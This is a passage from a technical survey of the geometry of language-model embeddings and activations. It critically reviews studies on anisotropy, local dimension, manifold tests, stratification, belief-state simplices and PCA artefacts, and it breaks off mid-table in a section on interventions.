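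After the subtraction, the cloud can still be longer in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures this with IsoScore, which is 1 when the vectors vary equally in every dimension and does not change when all vectors shift together. A vocabulary spread evenly over the sphere would score close to 1. But a score of 1 does not imply even spacing, because a clustered cloud also reaches it after whitening, which *Compression Hacking* (2025) lists among the remedies for anisotropy.

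Most recent models have input embeddings that point in widely spread directions rather than forming a narrow cone. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured average cosines of 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.06 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B. Only SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six models, had a high value, 0.45.

Shravan nevertheless describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2, because the average of its token vectors has a length of 22, compared with 0.35 for Llama. This comparison ignores the lengths of the individual token vectors. If those lengths are roughly equal within each model, the average vector is 22 percent as long as a token vector in GPT-OSS-120B and 36 percent as long in Llama, so Llama is the more anisotropic of the two.

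The vectors of text-embedding models are less evenly spread. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) encoded every vocabulary item as a separate sentence, and in most of the models tested the cosines followed a bell curve with a nonzero mean. Spreading the vectors more evenly does not always improve such models. The best degree of evenness seems to depend on the task, according to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025).

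Bernas and colleagues list several proposed causes of anisotropy, including how training treats rare tokens. Training lowers the score of each token that does not come next by moving its unembedding away from the current activation. Almost all updates to a rare token's unembedding are of this kind, so if the activations share a common direction, the unembeddings of rare tokens move together in the opposite direction.

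Bernas and colleagues also followed token embeddings through the later checkpoints of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions than those of rare tokens. The correlation between log frequency and distance from the average position was about −0.5. The pattern was weak or absent in two EuroBERT models. In models that show it, a rare token's neighbourhood depends partly on when training stopped, which complicates any measurement of the shape around a single token.

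### Estimating dimension by counting neighbours

On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface, the number quadruples. If tokens cover a shape of d dimensions evenly, the number N(r) within radius r grows in proportion to r^d, so

$$\log N(r) = d \log r + \text{constant}.$$

Plotting log N against log r then gives a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. The table shows this for three invented sets of points.

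| | Neighbours within 10 | Neighbours within 20 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve: a straight row of points, 1 apart | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Surface: a square grid of points, 1 apart | 316 | 1,256 | 2 |
| Equidistant set: 1,000 points, all 15 apart | 0 | 999 | None; the count jumps at 15 |

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly equidistant. Among 50,000 random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions, a typical vector's 1,000th-nearest neighbour is only about 2 percent farther away than its tenth-nearest. The slope between these two neighbours is about 260. A slope in the hundreds can therefore arise just because all neighbours are almost equally far away, without hundreds of meaningful directions.

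*The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) found a median slope of 498 for the GPT-2 tokens that contain no digits. At that slope, the number of neighbours grows a hundredfold while the radius grows by less than 1 percent. Over the radii used to measure the slope, most GPT-2 tokens therefore have nearly equidistant neighbours. The simplex picture predicts this, but it would also be true of unrelated vectors.

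A low slope is also ambiguous. Suppose all vectors are perpendicular to one another, the chosen token has length 1, and the lengths of the others are spread evenly between 1 and 3. A perpendicular vector of length b lies √(1 + b²) away, so shorter vectors are closer. Between radii of 2 and 3, the share of tokens within reach rises from 37 to 91 percent, a slope of about 2.3. This would look like evidence of a surface, even though no two tokens have related directions. Uneven density has a similar effect, because the method uses the number of tokens to measure volume.

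A token's nearest neighbours are often variants of the same word rather than related concepts. Shravan found that the five tokens closest to "run" in DeepSeek-V3-Base were all versions of "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. Across six models and 20 words, such variants made up about 46 percent of the five nearest neighbours. A measurement at a small radius may therefore reflect how a model stores spelling variants, while a larger radius takes in words with other meanings.

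### The manifold test and the fibre-bundle test

Robinson and colleagues introduced irregular tokens in a 2025 paper, where they used these plots to build statistical tests for input embeddings. Separate points are trivially a manifold, so the tests concern an imagined continuous shape from which the tokens are a sample.

The null hypothesis of the manifold test is that the shape around a token is a manifold without edges that does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. The reach measures both the bending and the closeness. At radii smaller than the reach, the plot should be a straight line, and the test rejects the hypothesis if the slope changes significantly in either direction.

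The condition on the reach is necessary because a smooth shape can also produce a change of slope. Around a point on a tightly wound spiral, the slope is 1 until the radius extends to the next turn, and then it rises towards 2. A rejection can therefore mean an irregularity, such as a joint between two pieces, or a smooth shape with tight bends. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens.

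The fibre-bundle test has a broader null hypothesis. A fibre bundle combines directions in which the shape extends far (the base) with directions in which it is narrow (the fibres), as in a long strip of paper. Around a point in the middle of the strip, the area within radius r grows with r² until the circle touches the edges, and later roughly in proportion to r. The slope falls from 2 to 1. In general, the volume V(r) grows as

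$$V(r) \sim \begin{cases} r^{D} & \text{for } r \le \rho,\\ V(\rho) + (r-\rho)^{b} & \text{for } r > \rho,\end{cases}$$

where D is the dimension of the whole shape, b is the smaller dimension of the base, and ρ is the radius at which the narrow directions run out. The slope may fall as the radius grows, but it may not rise, so a significant rise leads to rejection. Robinson and colleagues ran this test on one change of slope at a smaller radius and another at a larger radius.

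The balloon on a string would fail both tests. For a token on the string near the knot, the slope is 1 at small radii and rises when the radius reaches the balloon.

We can't infer anything about the shape from failing to reject either hypothesis. For example, the plot for "#" in GPT-2 has a slope of about 53 with no significant change, but Robinson and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply a manifold or a fibre bundle.

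The table gives their results at a significance level of 0.001. The chance column shows how many tokens would have p-values below that level in a single test if the null hypothesis were true for every token, without correcting for the number of tokens.

| | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
| Expected by chance, uncorrected | 50 | 32 | 32 | 50 |
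| Manifold rejections | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Fibre-bundle rejections, smaller radius | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fibre-bundle rejections, larger radius | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Median slope, smaller radius | 389 | 4,096 | 48 | 108 |
| Median slope, larger radius | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The strength of this evidence depends on the correction for multiple tests, which Robinson and colleagues say they applied but do not explain. All the rejections count if the correction is adequate, but if the listed p-values are uncorrected, only GPT-2 clearly has more rejections in the manifold test than expected by chance.

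Dividing a 5 percent error rate by the number of tokens in each model would then leave seven tokens that fail the manifold test: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. Only "Xan" would also fail the fibre-bundle test. One irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold with the assumed reach, but seven would not show that irregularity is common among tokens.

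### Which tokens are irregular

Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregular points arise where a token has several meanings, an idea from earlier research on word vectors. Their examples include "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs, and "aunder", a fragment of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. But the fibre-bundle rejections also include "Malaysian", "Thankfully" and "nuance", which have no obvious second meaning. Supporting the explanation would require showing that ambiguous tokens are more common among the rejections than in the rest of the vocabulary.

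The same problem affects the grammatical patterns the paper describes. About two thirds of the 68 irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the start of a word, but this is informative only if the share is lower in the whole vocabulary. The paper describes the irregular tokens in Pythia as nearly all fragments or meaningless sequences, although the list contains "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman".

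Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but no token written in Latin letters appears in both lists. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to differences in training. We would also expect this lack of overlap if many rejections were due to chance. It makes the ambiguity of English words a less likely cause of the rejections, since "monitor" is equally ambiguous for both models.

### Whether context can remove irregularities

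Robinson and colleagues argue that surrounding words cannot smooth out an irregular token at every context length. Let T be the shape on which the token embeddings lie. The input vectors for a sequence of w tokens then lie on T^w, the product of w copies of T. The argument relies on their claim that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be a manifold too. Suppose T is not a manifold. If T^(w−1) is a manifold, then T^w, its product with T, cannot be one. The input space could therefore be a manifold for every other length at best, and adding one token at any such length would make it irregular again.

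The claim fails for some spaces. For example, Bing's dogbone space is not a manifold, but its product with a line is. The argument works for simple joints, such as the one between a balloon and its string.

T^w contains the embeddings of the separate tokens before the model has processed them. A second theorem connects it to the output. If d is the dimension of some manifold that contains T, ℓ is the length of each vector, and m is the number of output tokens, the conditions are

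$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \le w.$$

Almost every transformer, in a technical sense, then maps T^w into the output without merging any points, so the irregularities remain in the output. Mistral, with w = ℓ = 4,096 and d = 48, needs 97 output tokens for this. GPT-2 would need 1,038, more than its context of 1,024, and Llemma also fails to meet the conditions. All four models meet them if d is taken from the larger radius.

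The choice of d is therefore decisive. The median slope may be too small, because d must be large enough for a manifold that contains every token, and half the tokens have slopes above the median. The theorem also covers almost all possible transformers, so a particular trained one could be an exception. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to give less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work. An irregularity that persists somewhere in the space of all prompts also could have no effect on the loop of months.

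### Evidence for pieces of different dimension

The claim that the space is stratified, meaning that pieces of different dimension meet, needs evidence beyond the rejection of a smooth shape. The 2024 study inferred stratification from local dimensions that vary across the vocabulary and from bends in the plots of individual tokens. It treated any change of slope as a clear sign that the space is not a manifold. This is too strict, because the slope for the strip of paper falls from 2 to 1 even though the strip is a smooth surface with edges.

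The clearest contrast in *The structure of the token space for large language models* is in GPT-2, where the median dimension was 15.8 for the 1,694 tokens with digits and 498 for the rest. Among the tokens without digits, those with low dimensions were mostly whole words related to dates and current events, and word fragments became more common as the dimension rose. Llemma and Mistral have only 44 and 31 tokens with digits, too few for a reliable comparison, and nearly half of those appeared to be isolated from all other tokens.

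The absolute numbers are much less certain than the contrast. For Llemma tokens without digits, the 2024 study gives a median dimension of 10.5, whereas the 2025 paper gives 4,096 for the vocabulary at the smaller radius and 11 at the larger one. The model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and the lower and upper quartiles are also 4,096, so this value looks more like the method's upper limit than a measurement.

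Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for pieces in the last-layer activations of whole texts. They took 500 samples from each of six collections of reviews, tweets and news, and trained a mixture of seven experts to reconstruct the activations. Each expert could use a different number of directions, from 8 to 32, and a gating network set how much each one contributed to a text's reconstruction. They then sorted the texts into five pieces and counted the principal components needed to explain 75 percent of the variation in each. The counts ranged from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa, from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 3 to 12 in a small DeepSeek model. Texts from similar sources tended to fall into the same piece.

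This is weak evidence for separate layers, because Li and Sarwate fixed the number of pieces at five in advance. Their method would also divide a single smooth cloud into five parts, which could easily differ in dimension, and they report no comparison with such a cloud. The number of directions that the experts used is a partial check. In RoBERTa, the five pieces have the same order by number of directions as by component count. In the DeepSeek model the orders differ, because the piece with the fewest components used more directions than the piece with nine.

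The linear representation hypothesis also allows pieces of different dimension. Texts with two active features would fill flat two-dimensional pieces, texts with three would fill three-dimensional ones, and the pieces would meet wherever a feature's strength falls to zero. Fixed directions alone would then produce a stratified space. To reject fixed directions, researchers would have to show that the pieces are curved or that positions within them follow the meaning of a single concept.

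*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) found a similar variation in local dimension in an agent trained to play a game, where the dimension tended to rise just before the agent reached a coin. There is reasonable evidence that local dimension differs between regions, most clearly for digits in GPT-2, but much weaker evidence for distinct pieces that join at identifiable places.

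### Local geometry shared across models

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that models of different sizes within a family share much of their geometry, even though irregularities can differ between two models with the same vocabulary. They computed the cosines between 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them across models. The correlations were high for most pairs within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. The larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output embeddings, were an exception: their input embeddings matched less well, although their unembeddings matched well.

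To compare neighbourhoods, Lee and colleagues approximated each token's vector by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours,

$$e_i \approx \sum_j W_{ij}\,e_j, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1,$$

and checked whether different models gave the same weights. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole cloud does not change these weights, so they can be compared even when the vectors have different numbers of entries. Most tokens had similar weights across models of a family, including in the Llama 3 input embeddings. Some had no similarity at all, possibly because they were almost absent from the training data and kept their random starting vectors.

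The high correlations between models are evidence against a purely random arrangement. If models placed unrelated directions at random, their cosines would still vary slightly around zero, but the variations in one model would not predict those in another. The departures from equal spacing are therefore reproducible, but they do not necessarily reflect meaning, because spelling variants and word frequency could also produce the same pattern in every model.

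Lee and colleagues also estimated local dimension. They took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 percent of their variation. In GPT-2 medium, "56" had a dimension of 508, "2018" had 588, and the fragment "oit" had 635. The order is the same as in the 2024 study, where tokens with digits had low dimensions and fragments had high ones, but Lee and colleagues' values for digits are more than 30 times as large.

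Lee and colleagues conclude that the embeddings lie on a manifold of lower dimension. But the estimated local dimension was about 605 for random vectors with token embeddings as neighbours and 611 for a random cloud, so even the estimate for the token "56" is only 17 percent below that of the random cloud. The ranking of tokens by local dimension is more informative than the values themselves. It was similar across the GPT-2 models and across the Llama 3 models, but much less so in Gemma 2.

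The similarities extend beyond the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the unembeddings of two models and used it to convert vectors that steer one model's behaviour. The converted vectors also steered the other model.

### Dimension from layer to layer

Activations need a different estimator, because the number of possible contexts has no limit and any sample of them is sparse. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, used one that needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If μ_i is the second distance divided by the first, the estimated dimension for n points is

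$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

The typical dimension of the whole cloud in a layer (its intrinsic dimension) can be estimated by comparing the distances from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The geometric mean of the ratio of the second distance to the first is about 2.7 on a curve and 1.05 in 20 dimensions.

Mabrok collected about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia passages in six models of the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In every model, the estimated dimension rose to a peak of 19 to 22 in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. The peak was nearly the same in models with 768 dimensions as in models with 2,048. A second estimator, which uses more neighbours, gave peaks of 23 to 30 and values of 11 to 17 in the final layer. Mabrok cites earlier studies that found a similar rise and fall in image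 networks and in models of proteins.

The rise and fall is consistent with early layers adding information from the context and later layers discarding information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Mabrok also takes the estimates as support for a smooth manifold in every layer after the embeddings. However, both estimators assume that the dimension is uniform near each point, and a mixture of 10- and 30-dimensional pieces could give an average close to 20. With so few points, estimates of high dimensions also tend to be too low.

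A local dimension of about 20 is consistent with both fixed directions and curved shapes. Twenty features with fixed directions and independently varying strengths would give a local dimension of 20, and so would ten features that each vary over a surface.

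## Observed loops, curves and surfaces in model activations

To study how a model arranges the values of a single concept, researchers collect activations for many of those values, such as a hundred different years, and compare distances between the vectors with distances between the values. A local dimension of about 20 is not enough to determine this arrangement. The values of ordered concepts usually appear in order in the activations, which would not happen if the model represented them as unrelated. But many of these tests first apply PCA or a fitted linear map to the activations, and both can change the apparent distances between points.

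### From distances between values to lengths of paths

In the theory of Modell and colleagues, a feature is a metric space, a set of values with distances between them. The continuous match between each value z and a unit vector φ(z), which they call the continuous correspondence hypothesis, does not fix distances between the vectors, so a loop of dates could be stretched in some places and squeezed in others. They therefore add the assumption that cosine similarity reflects distance between nearby values:

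$$\cos\bigl(\phi(z),\phi(z')\bigr) = g\bigl(d(z,z')^2\bigr) \quad \text{whenever } d(z,z') \le \varepsilon,$$

where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases from zero onwards. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Close to zero, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is approximately d√(−2g′(0)). We can divide any path into steps short enough for this approximation, and adding up the steps gives the theorem

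$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta),$$

where η is a path through the values and γ is the matching path through the vectors. Up to one constant, path lengths inside the model equal path lengths in the concept.

The theorem constrains only distances along the path, so it also holds for a suitable smooth curve through the corners of a simplex. It does not apply to twelve separate months, because no continuous path leads from one to the next.

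### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, dates and years. For colours and dates they used OpenAI's text embeddings, and each formed a bent loop, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel. Only the years came from activations inside a language model. The years 1900 to 1999, taken from layer 7 of GPT-2 small after an SAE had separated them from unrelated features, formed an open curve.

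To check the order of the years, the researchers connected each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far each year was from 1900 along these connections. Kendall's rank correlation with the true order was 0.97, so about 98.5 percent of all pairs of years were in the right order. If every year were equally far from every other, chance would determine which years were nearest neighbours. The result is therefore direct evidence against a regular simplex of years in GPT-2.

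The rank correlation measures only order. Path lengths were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were farther apart on the curve. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation with path lengths was 0.99. They chose this scale after the linear one had failed, so the fit needs to be confirmed on other data.

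For dates, with distances counted in days around the year, the correlation was 0.97. The evidence for colours was weak. Both results required projecting the embeddings onto their first few principal components. The remaining components often had clear structure too, so Modell and colleagues doubt that they are noise and suspect that a simple circle or line can't fully describe similarity of meaning.

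The path-length test is also fairly easy to pass. If each year differed from the one before by an equal step in a new, perpendicular direction, the points would not lie on a smooth curve, but distances along the connections would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of years.

### Why a line bends through several dimensions

A timeline needs only one dimension, or an arc in two if all its vectors must have length one. Modell and colleagues suggest that models use more dimensions because each layer extracts information from activations largely through linear functions. A linear function can recover the year from an arc, but recovering the year's square or cube as well requires further components proportional to those powers. For linear functions to recover every polynomial in the year up to order p, the curve must pass through p + 2 dimensions.

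If a model placed dates on a flat circle, a linear function of their positions could rise and fall only once a year. It could measure how close a date is to midsummer, but not how close it is to the nearest equinox, because that closeness peaks in both March and September. Bending the loop into a saddle adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which lets a linear function measure closeness to the nearest equinox too.

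This argument is about usefulness, but the word statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied produce the same waves whether or not the waves are useful. The bending alone therefore does not show that a model uses the additional functions.

### Scoring rival shapes on the same activations

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared the two pictures most directly in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They scored seven shapes, including an equidistant arrangement, on the same activations.

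Their prompts describe three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and end with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". Each activation gets a label, in this case the date that belongs to the correct answer. For each candidate shape, a formula gives the ideal distance between any two labels. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) turns these distances into ideal coordinates in three dimensions and fits a linear map W from the activations to the coordinates. It then measures the misfit, called stress, on activations that it did not use for fitting:

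$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert - d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

A perfect fit has a stress of zero. The candidate shapes were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a circle of discrete steps, and "cluster". In the cluster shape, equal labels are at distance 0 and different labels are at distance 1, which makes it a regular simplex. The table shows the reported scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, converted to stress.

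| Labels | Best of the other six shapes | Its stress | Stress of equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Times of day | Circle | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Years of notable events | Semicircle | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Frequencies, such as "every day" | Logarithmic line | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Seasons | Semicircle | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |
| Parts of the day | Circle | 0.00097 | 0.00093 |

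Another shape fit clearly better than equal spacing for dates, times, years, durations and frequencies, while equal spacing fit narrowly best for seasons and parts of the day. Neither outcome is good evidence about spacing, because three dimensions have room for only four equidistant points. There are four seasons and four parts of the day, but 365 dates. If each date occurs once, the method's coordinates for equal spacing have a stress of at least 0.83, so another shape would have fit better even if the activations had formed a perfect simplex. Tiblias and colleagues point out this limit and also tried up to ten dimensions, which have room for eleven equidistant points.

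The linear map also favours the ordered shapes, because it can stretch some directions and discard others. Suppose the twelve months formed a regular simplex and every date had the activation of its month. A linear map could still place the months around a circle with a stress of about 0.01, lower than the 0.10 for the real activations. The narrow wins for equal spacing have a similar explanation, since a linear map can move four tight groups that span three dimensions onto any four points, whether on a line, a square or a tetrahedron. When the question had only two answers, a warm or a cold month, six of the seven shapes received identical scores.

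SMDS therefore shows that a linear map can extract the order of the dates from the activations, but not how far apart the dates are. The fitting did not create this order, since shuffling the date labels raised the circle's stress to 0.37.

When the same kind of prompt ended with a question about seasons, the fitted picture at the last token changed from a loop to four clusters. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model changes how it represents the dates to suit the question. This is plausible, but they also changed the labels from 365 dates to four seasons, and that change alone would alter the fitted picture.

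The activations for prompts about where people live also formed a surface. In all three models, a sphere fitted them better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sphere had a stress of 0.10, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the alternatives. In the experiments on time, the Qwen and Gemma models had well-formed shapes even though their answers were no better than chance, so a clear shape does not imply that a model can use it.

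### Arrangements that recur across models and subjects

Months and years are unusually orderly, but Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied general vocabulary in 23 models from six families. They treated each word as a cloud of points, one for each context, and compared the Gram matrices of different models using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two matrices have the same pattern, regardless of scale. For about 300 words in identical prompts, the alignment stayed above 0.7 at most depths for most pairs of models. It was weaker when they scrambled the contexts or compared the models with static word vectors, so word co-occurrence alone does not explain the match.

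If words were exactly equidistant, there would be no pattern to match between models. But the measure ignores the pattern's size, so slight departures from equal spacing would score as high as large ones if all models shared them.

Hu and colleagues also compared about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with the same words in prompts about feelings, sensory properties or typical situations. The first principal component of the resulting shifts explained only 7 to 15 percent of their variation, so a new context does not move all words in the same direction. Distances between concepts in one template may not hold in another. The shifts are not random, though, since similarities between them in Qwen2.5-7B helped predict the shifts of unseen words in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

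Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, asked whether a model arranges related subjects in similar ways. In a small Gemma model, they computed a vector for each of 18 water terms, such as "icy water" and "steam", and for each temperature from −20 to 110 °C. They then matched steps between water terms with steps between temperatures. For example, the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" corresponds to the step from 1 to 100 °C. For 49 such steps, they measured how similar the water steps were to one another, and did the same for the temperature steps. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. The two subjects therefore had similar arrangements, although corresponding steps pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of 0.07.

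The shuffled baseline already includes any match that equal spacing would produce. In a regular simplex, the cosine between two steps depends only on whether they share an endpoint, and shuffling the labels does not change that. Two regular simplices would match completely both before and after shuffling, so the excess over 0.31 is evidence of unequal distances.

Cowley and colleagues found similar matches between war and argument, food and ideas, and size and importance, and repeated the main results in two models with 32 billion parameters. The match between food and ideas was fragile, and only two of ten pairs of professions passed the test. They speculate that each subject must stay easy to compare with several others, and that these overlapping requirements bend its shape through extra dimensions. They did not test whether models use the matches.

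### Simplices with a meaningful interior

In the simplices that Park and colleagues propose for categories, the corners represent the alternatives and the interior has no separate role. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues found simplices whose interior points matter as much as the corners, because each point represents a degree of uncertainty.

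They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the row vector η contains these probabilities, the belief after the next token x is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

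where entry (i, j) of T^(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. Because the probabilities add up to one, every belief is a point in a probability simplex.

One of their processes emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who does not know the position in the cycle gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. This belief is the centre of a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. After a 0, the next digit is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that the random digit comes next, so the belief is at a corner. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the centre and at this corner, but at the corner the observer also knows the two digits after it.

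For a different process with three states, optimal beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict these beliefs from a transformer's 64-dimensional activations, and the predictions reproduced the fractal, even on held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre. In another process, many distinct beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining activations from all layers.

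The simplex appears in coordinates fitted by the regression. An uneven triangle in the activations would look the same in those coordinates, so these results are not evidence that the corners are equally far apart. They show that positions between the corners, not just the corners, have a definite meaning. In a belief simplex for months, for example, the midpoint between January and February would mean that the two are equally likely.

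Belief states also appear in models not trained for the purpose. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. After the models had seen 15,000 letters, linear regression recovered the beliefs on held-out positions with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In the processes where theory predicts a difference, the activations contained more information about beliefs than next-token probabilities could provide. Even so, the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a method that uses the last three to five letters. Long strings of F, Q and V are also very different from ordinary text.

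There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief simplices in large pretrained models. A cluster of SAE directions can span a simplex without representing a mixture of alternatives, because each direction covers a different range of some property of the context. In that case, the best single direction predicts as well as the position in the simplex. Only one cluster was supported by both prediction and an intervention on the model.

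### Sums of simplices and other polytopes

A text has many hidden variables at once. Five independent variables with three states each have 243 combinations, and a single simplex with a corner for every combination has 242 dimensions. Giving each variable its own triangle takes only ten dimensions in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares these two kinds of representation on artificial data and finds that transformers tend to learn the second, with the variables in perpendicular subspaces. In the five-variable example, an activation would then be a sum of five points, one from each triangle.

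Fel and colleagues propose a more general version in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The Minkowski sum of two shapes contains every point that we can reach by adding a point of one shape to a point of the other. For instance, a triangle and a perpendicular line segment give a prism. Under the hypothesis, an activation has the form

$$x = p_1 + \dots + p_m, \qquad p_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,a_{ik}, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1.$$

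The vectors a_ik are the extreme points, or archetypes, of polytope i. The weights within a polytope must add up to one, so increasing the weight on one archetype reduces the total weight on the others, whereas the linear representation hypothesis gives each direction its own strength. A polytope need not be a simplex, and its archetypes need not be equally spaced.

The argument for this form is based on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with positive weights that add up to one, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. A layer adds up the outputs of several heads, which explains the sum of convex pieces. However, the hypothesis needs archetypes that stay fixed across many inputs, and the vectors that a head averages change with the input. Fel and colleagues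 studied DINO, an image model, so the hypothesis is still a proposal for language models.

Such a sum can be ambiguous. For example, adding a triangle to an upside-down copy of itself gives a hexagon, and a point near the middle of the hexagon is the sum of many different pairs of points, one from each triangle. The ambiguity disappears when the shapes lie in perpendicular subspaces, as they do in the factored representations.

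### Shapes that come from the prompts or from PCA

A loop in a plot can reflect the choice of prompts. If the prompts differ only in the name of the month, the month accounts for nearly all the variation, so PCA will show it. The same loop might be a minor detail in ordinary text. Tiblias and colleagues measured the similarity of prompts on a scale where 1 means identical text. Their own prompts, which still follow fixed templates, averaged between 0.80 and 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the weekday and month prompts of Engels and colleagues.

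Context can also create a loop. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a Gemma model along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote ordinary text. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and averaged its activations for each of the eight directions. In the first two principal components, the averages formed a ring in the same order as the original.

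This ring was partly an artefact. Just after a change, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each average moves towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the PCA plot because other differences between the states were larger. A direct search then found a plane in which the averages still followed the ring. Of all 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best and explained 38 percent of the variation between the averages.

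Eight equally spaced points would give 29 percent in any order, because a plane contains two of their seven dimensions. The eight states therefore had a real but modest tendency to form a ring.

Points inside a regular simplex can look like a ring. Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an ideal observer of the same text. These beliefs lie, by definition, in a simplex with eight equidistant corners, but a PCA plot of them shows a ring, presumably because the observer is mostly uncertain between neighbouring states. If a model represents uncertainty between equally spaced months, a plot of its activations could form a loop for the same reason.

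Open curves have a similar problem. In the earlier example, each of 100 years differs from the one before by an equal step in a new, perpendicular direction. The path turns a right angle at every year and occupies 99 dimensions, yet PCA assigns 61 percent of the variation to the first component and 15 percent to the second. Over the 100 years, the first component follows half a wave, cos u, and the second follows a full wave, cos 2u. Since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arch.

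Many other sequences whose items become gradually less similar with distance produce the same kind of arch. An arch of years is therefore good evidence that nearby years have similar vectors, but not that the model stores time on a smooth, U-shaped curve.

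## Interventions that test whether the model uses the shape

When a plot shows the months in a loop, the loop may only reflect word statistics, and the model may answer questions about months some other way. To test whether the model uses a shape, researchers edit an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes to match the new position on the shape. If moving a vector two sevenths of the way around a loop of weekdays shifts the answer by two days, later layers must use the position on the loop.

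Many successful edits would have worked whatever the shape. If we replace the whole activation for Monday with the one for Thursday, the model should behave as if it had read "Thursday", whether the days lie on a circle or at the corners of a simplex. To distinguish the two shapes, we have to keep only a few dimensions of the activation or put it somewhere between the known points.

### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

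Suppose that the vectors for the seven days have length one and that the model scores each day by its inner product with the activation. The table gives the scores when the activation lies halfway between Monday and Thursday.

| | Monday and Thursday | Tuesday and Wednesday | Friday to Sunday |
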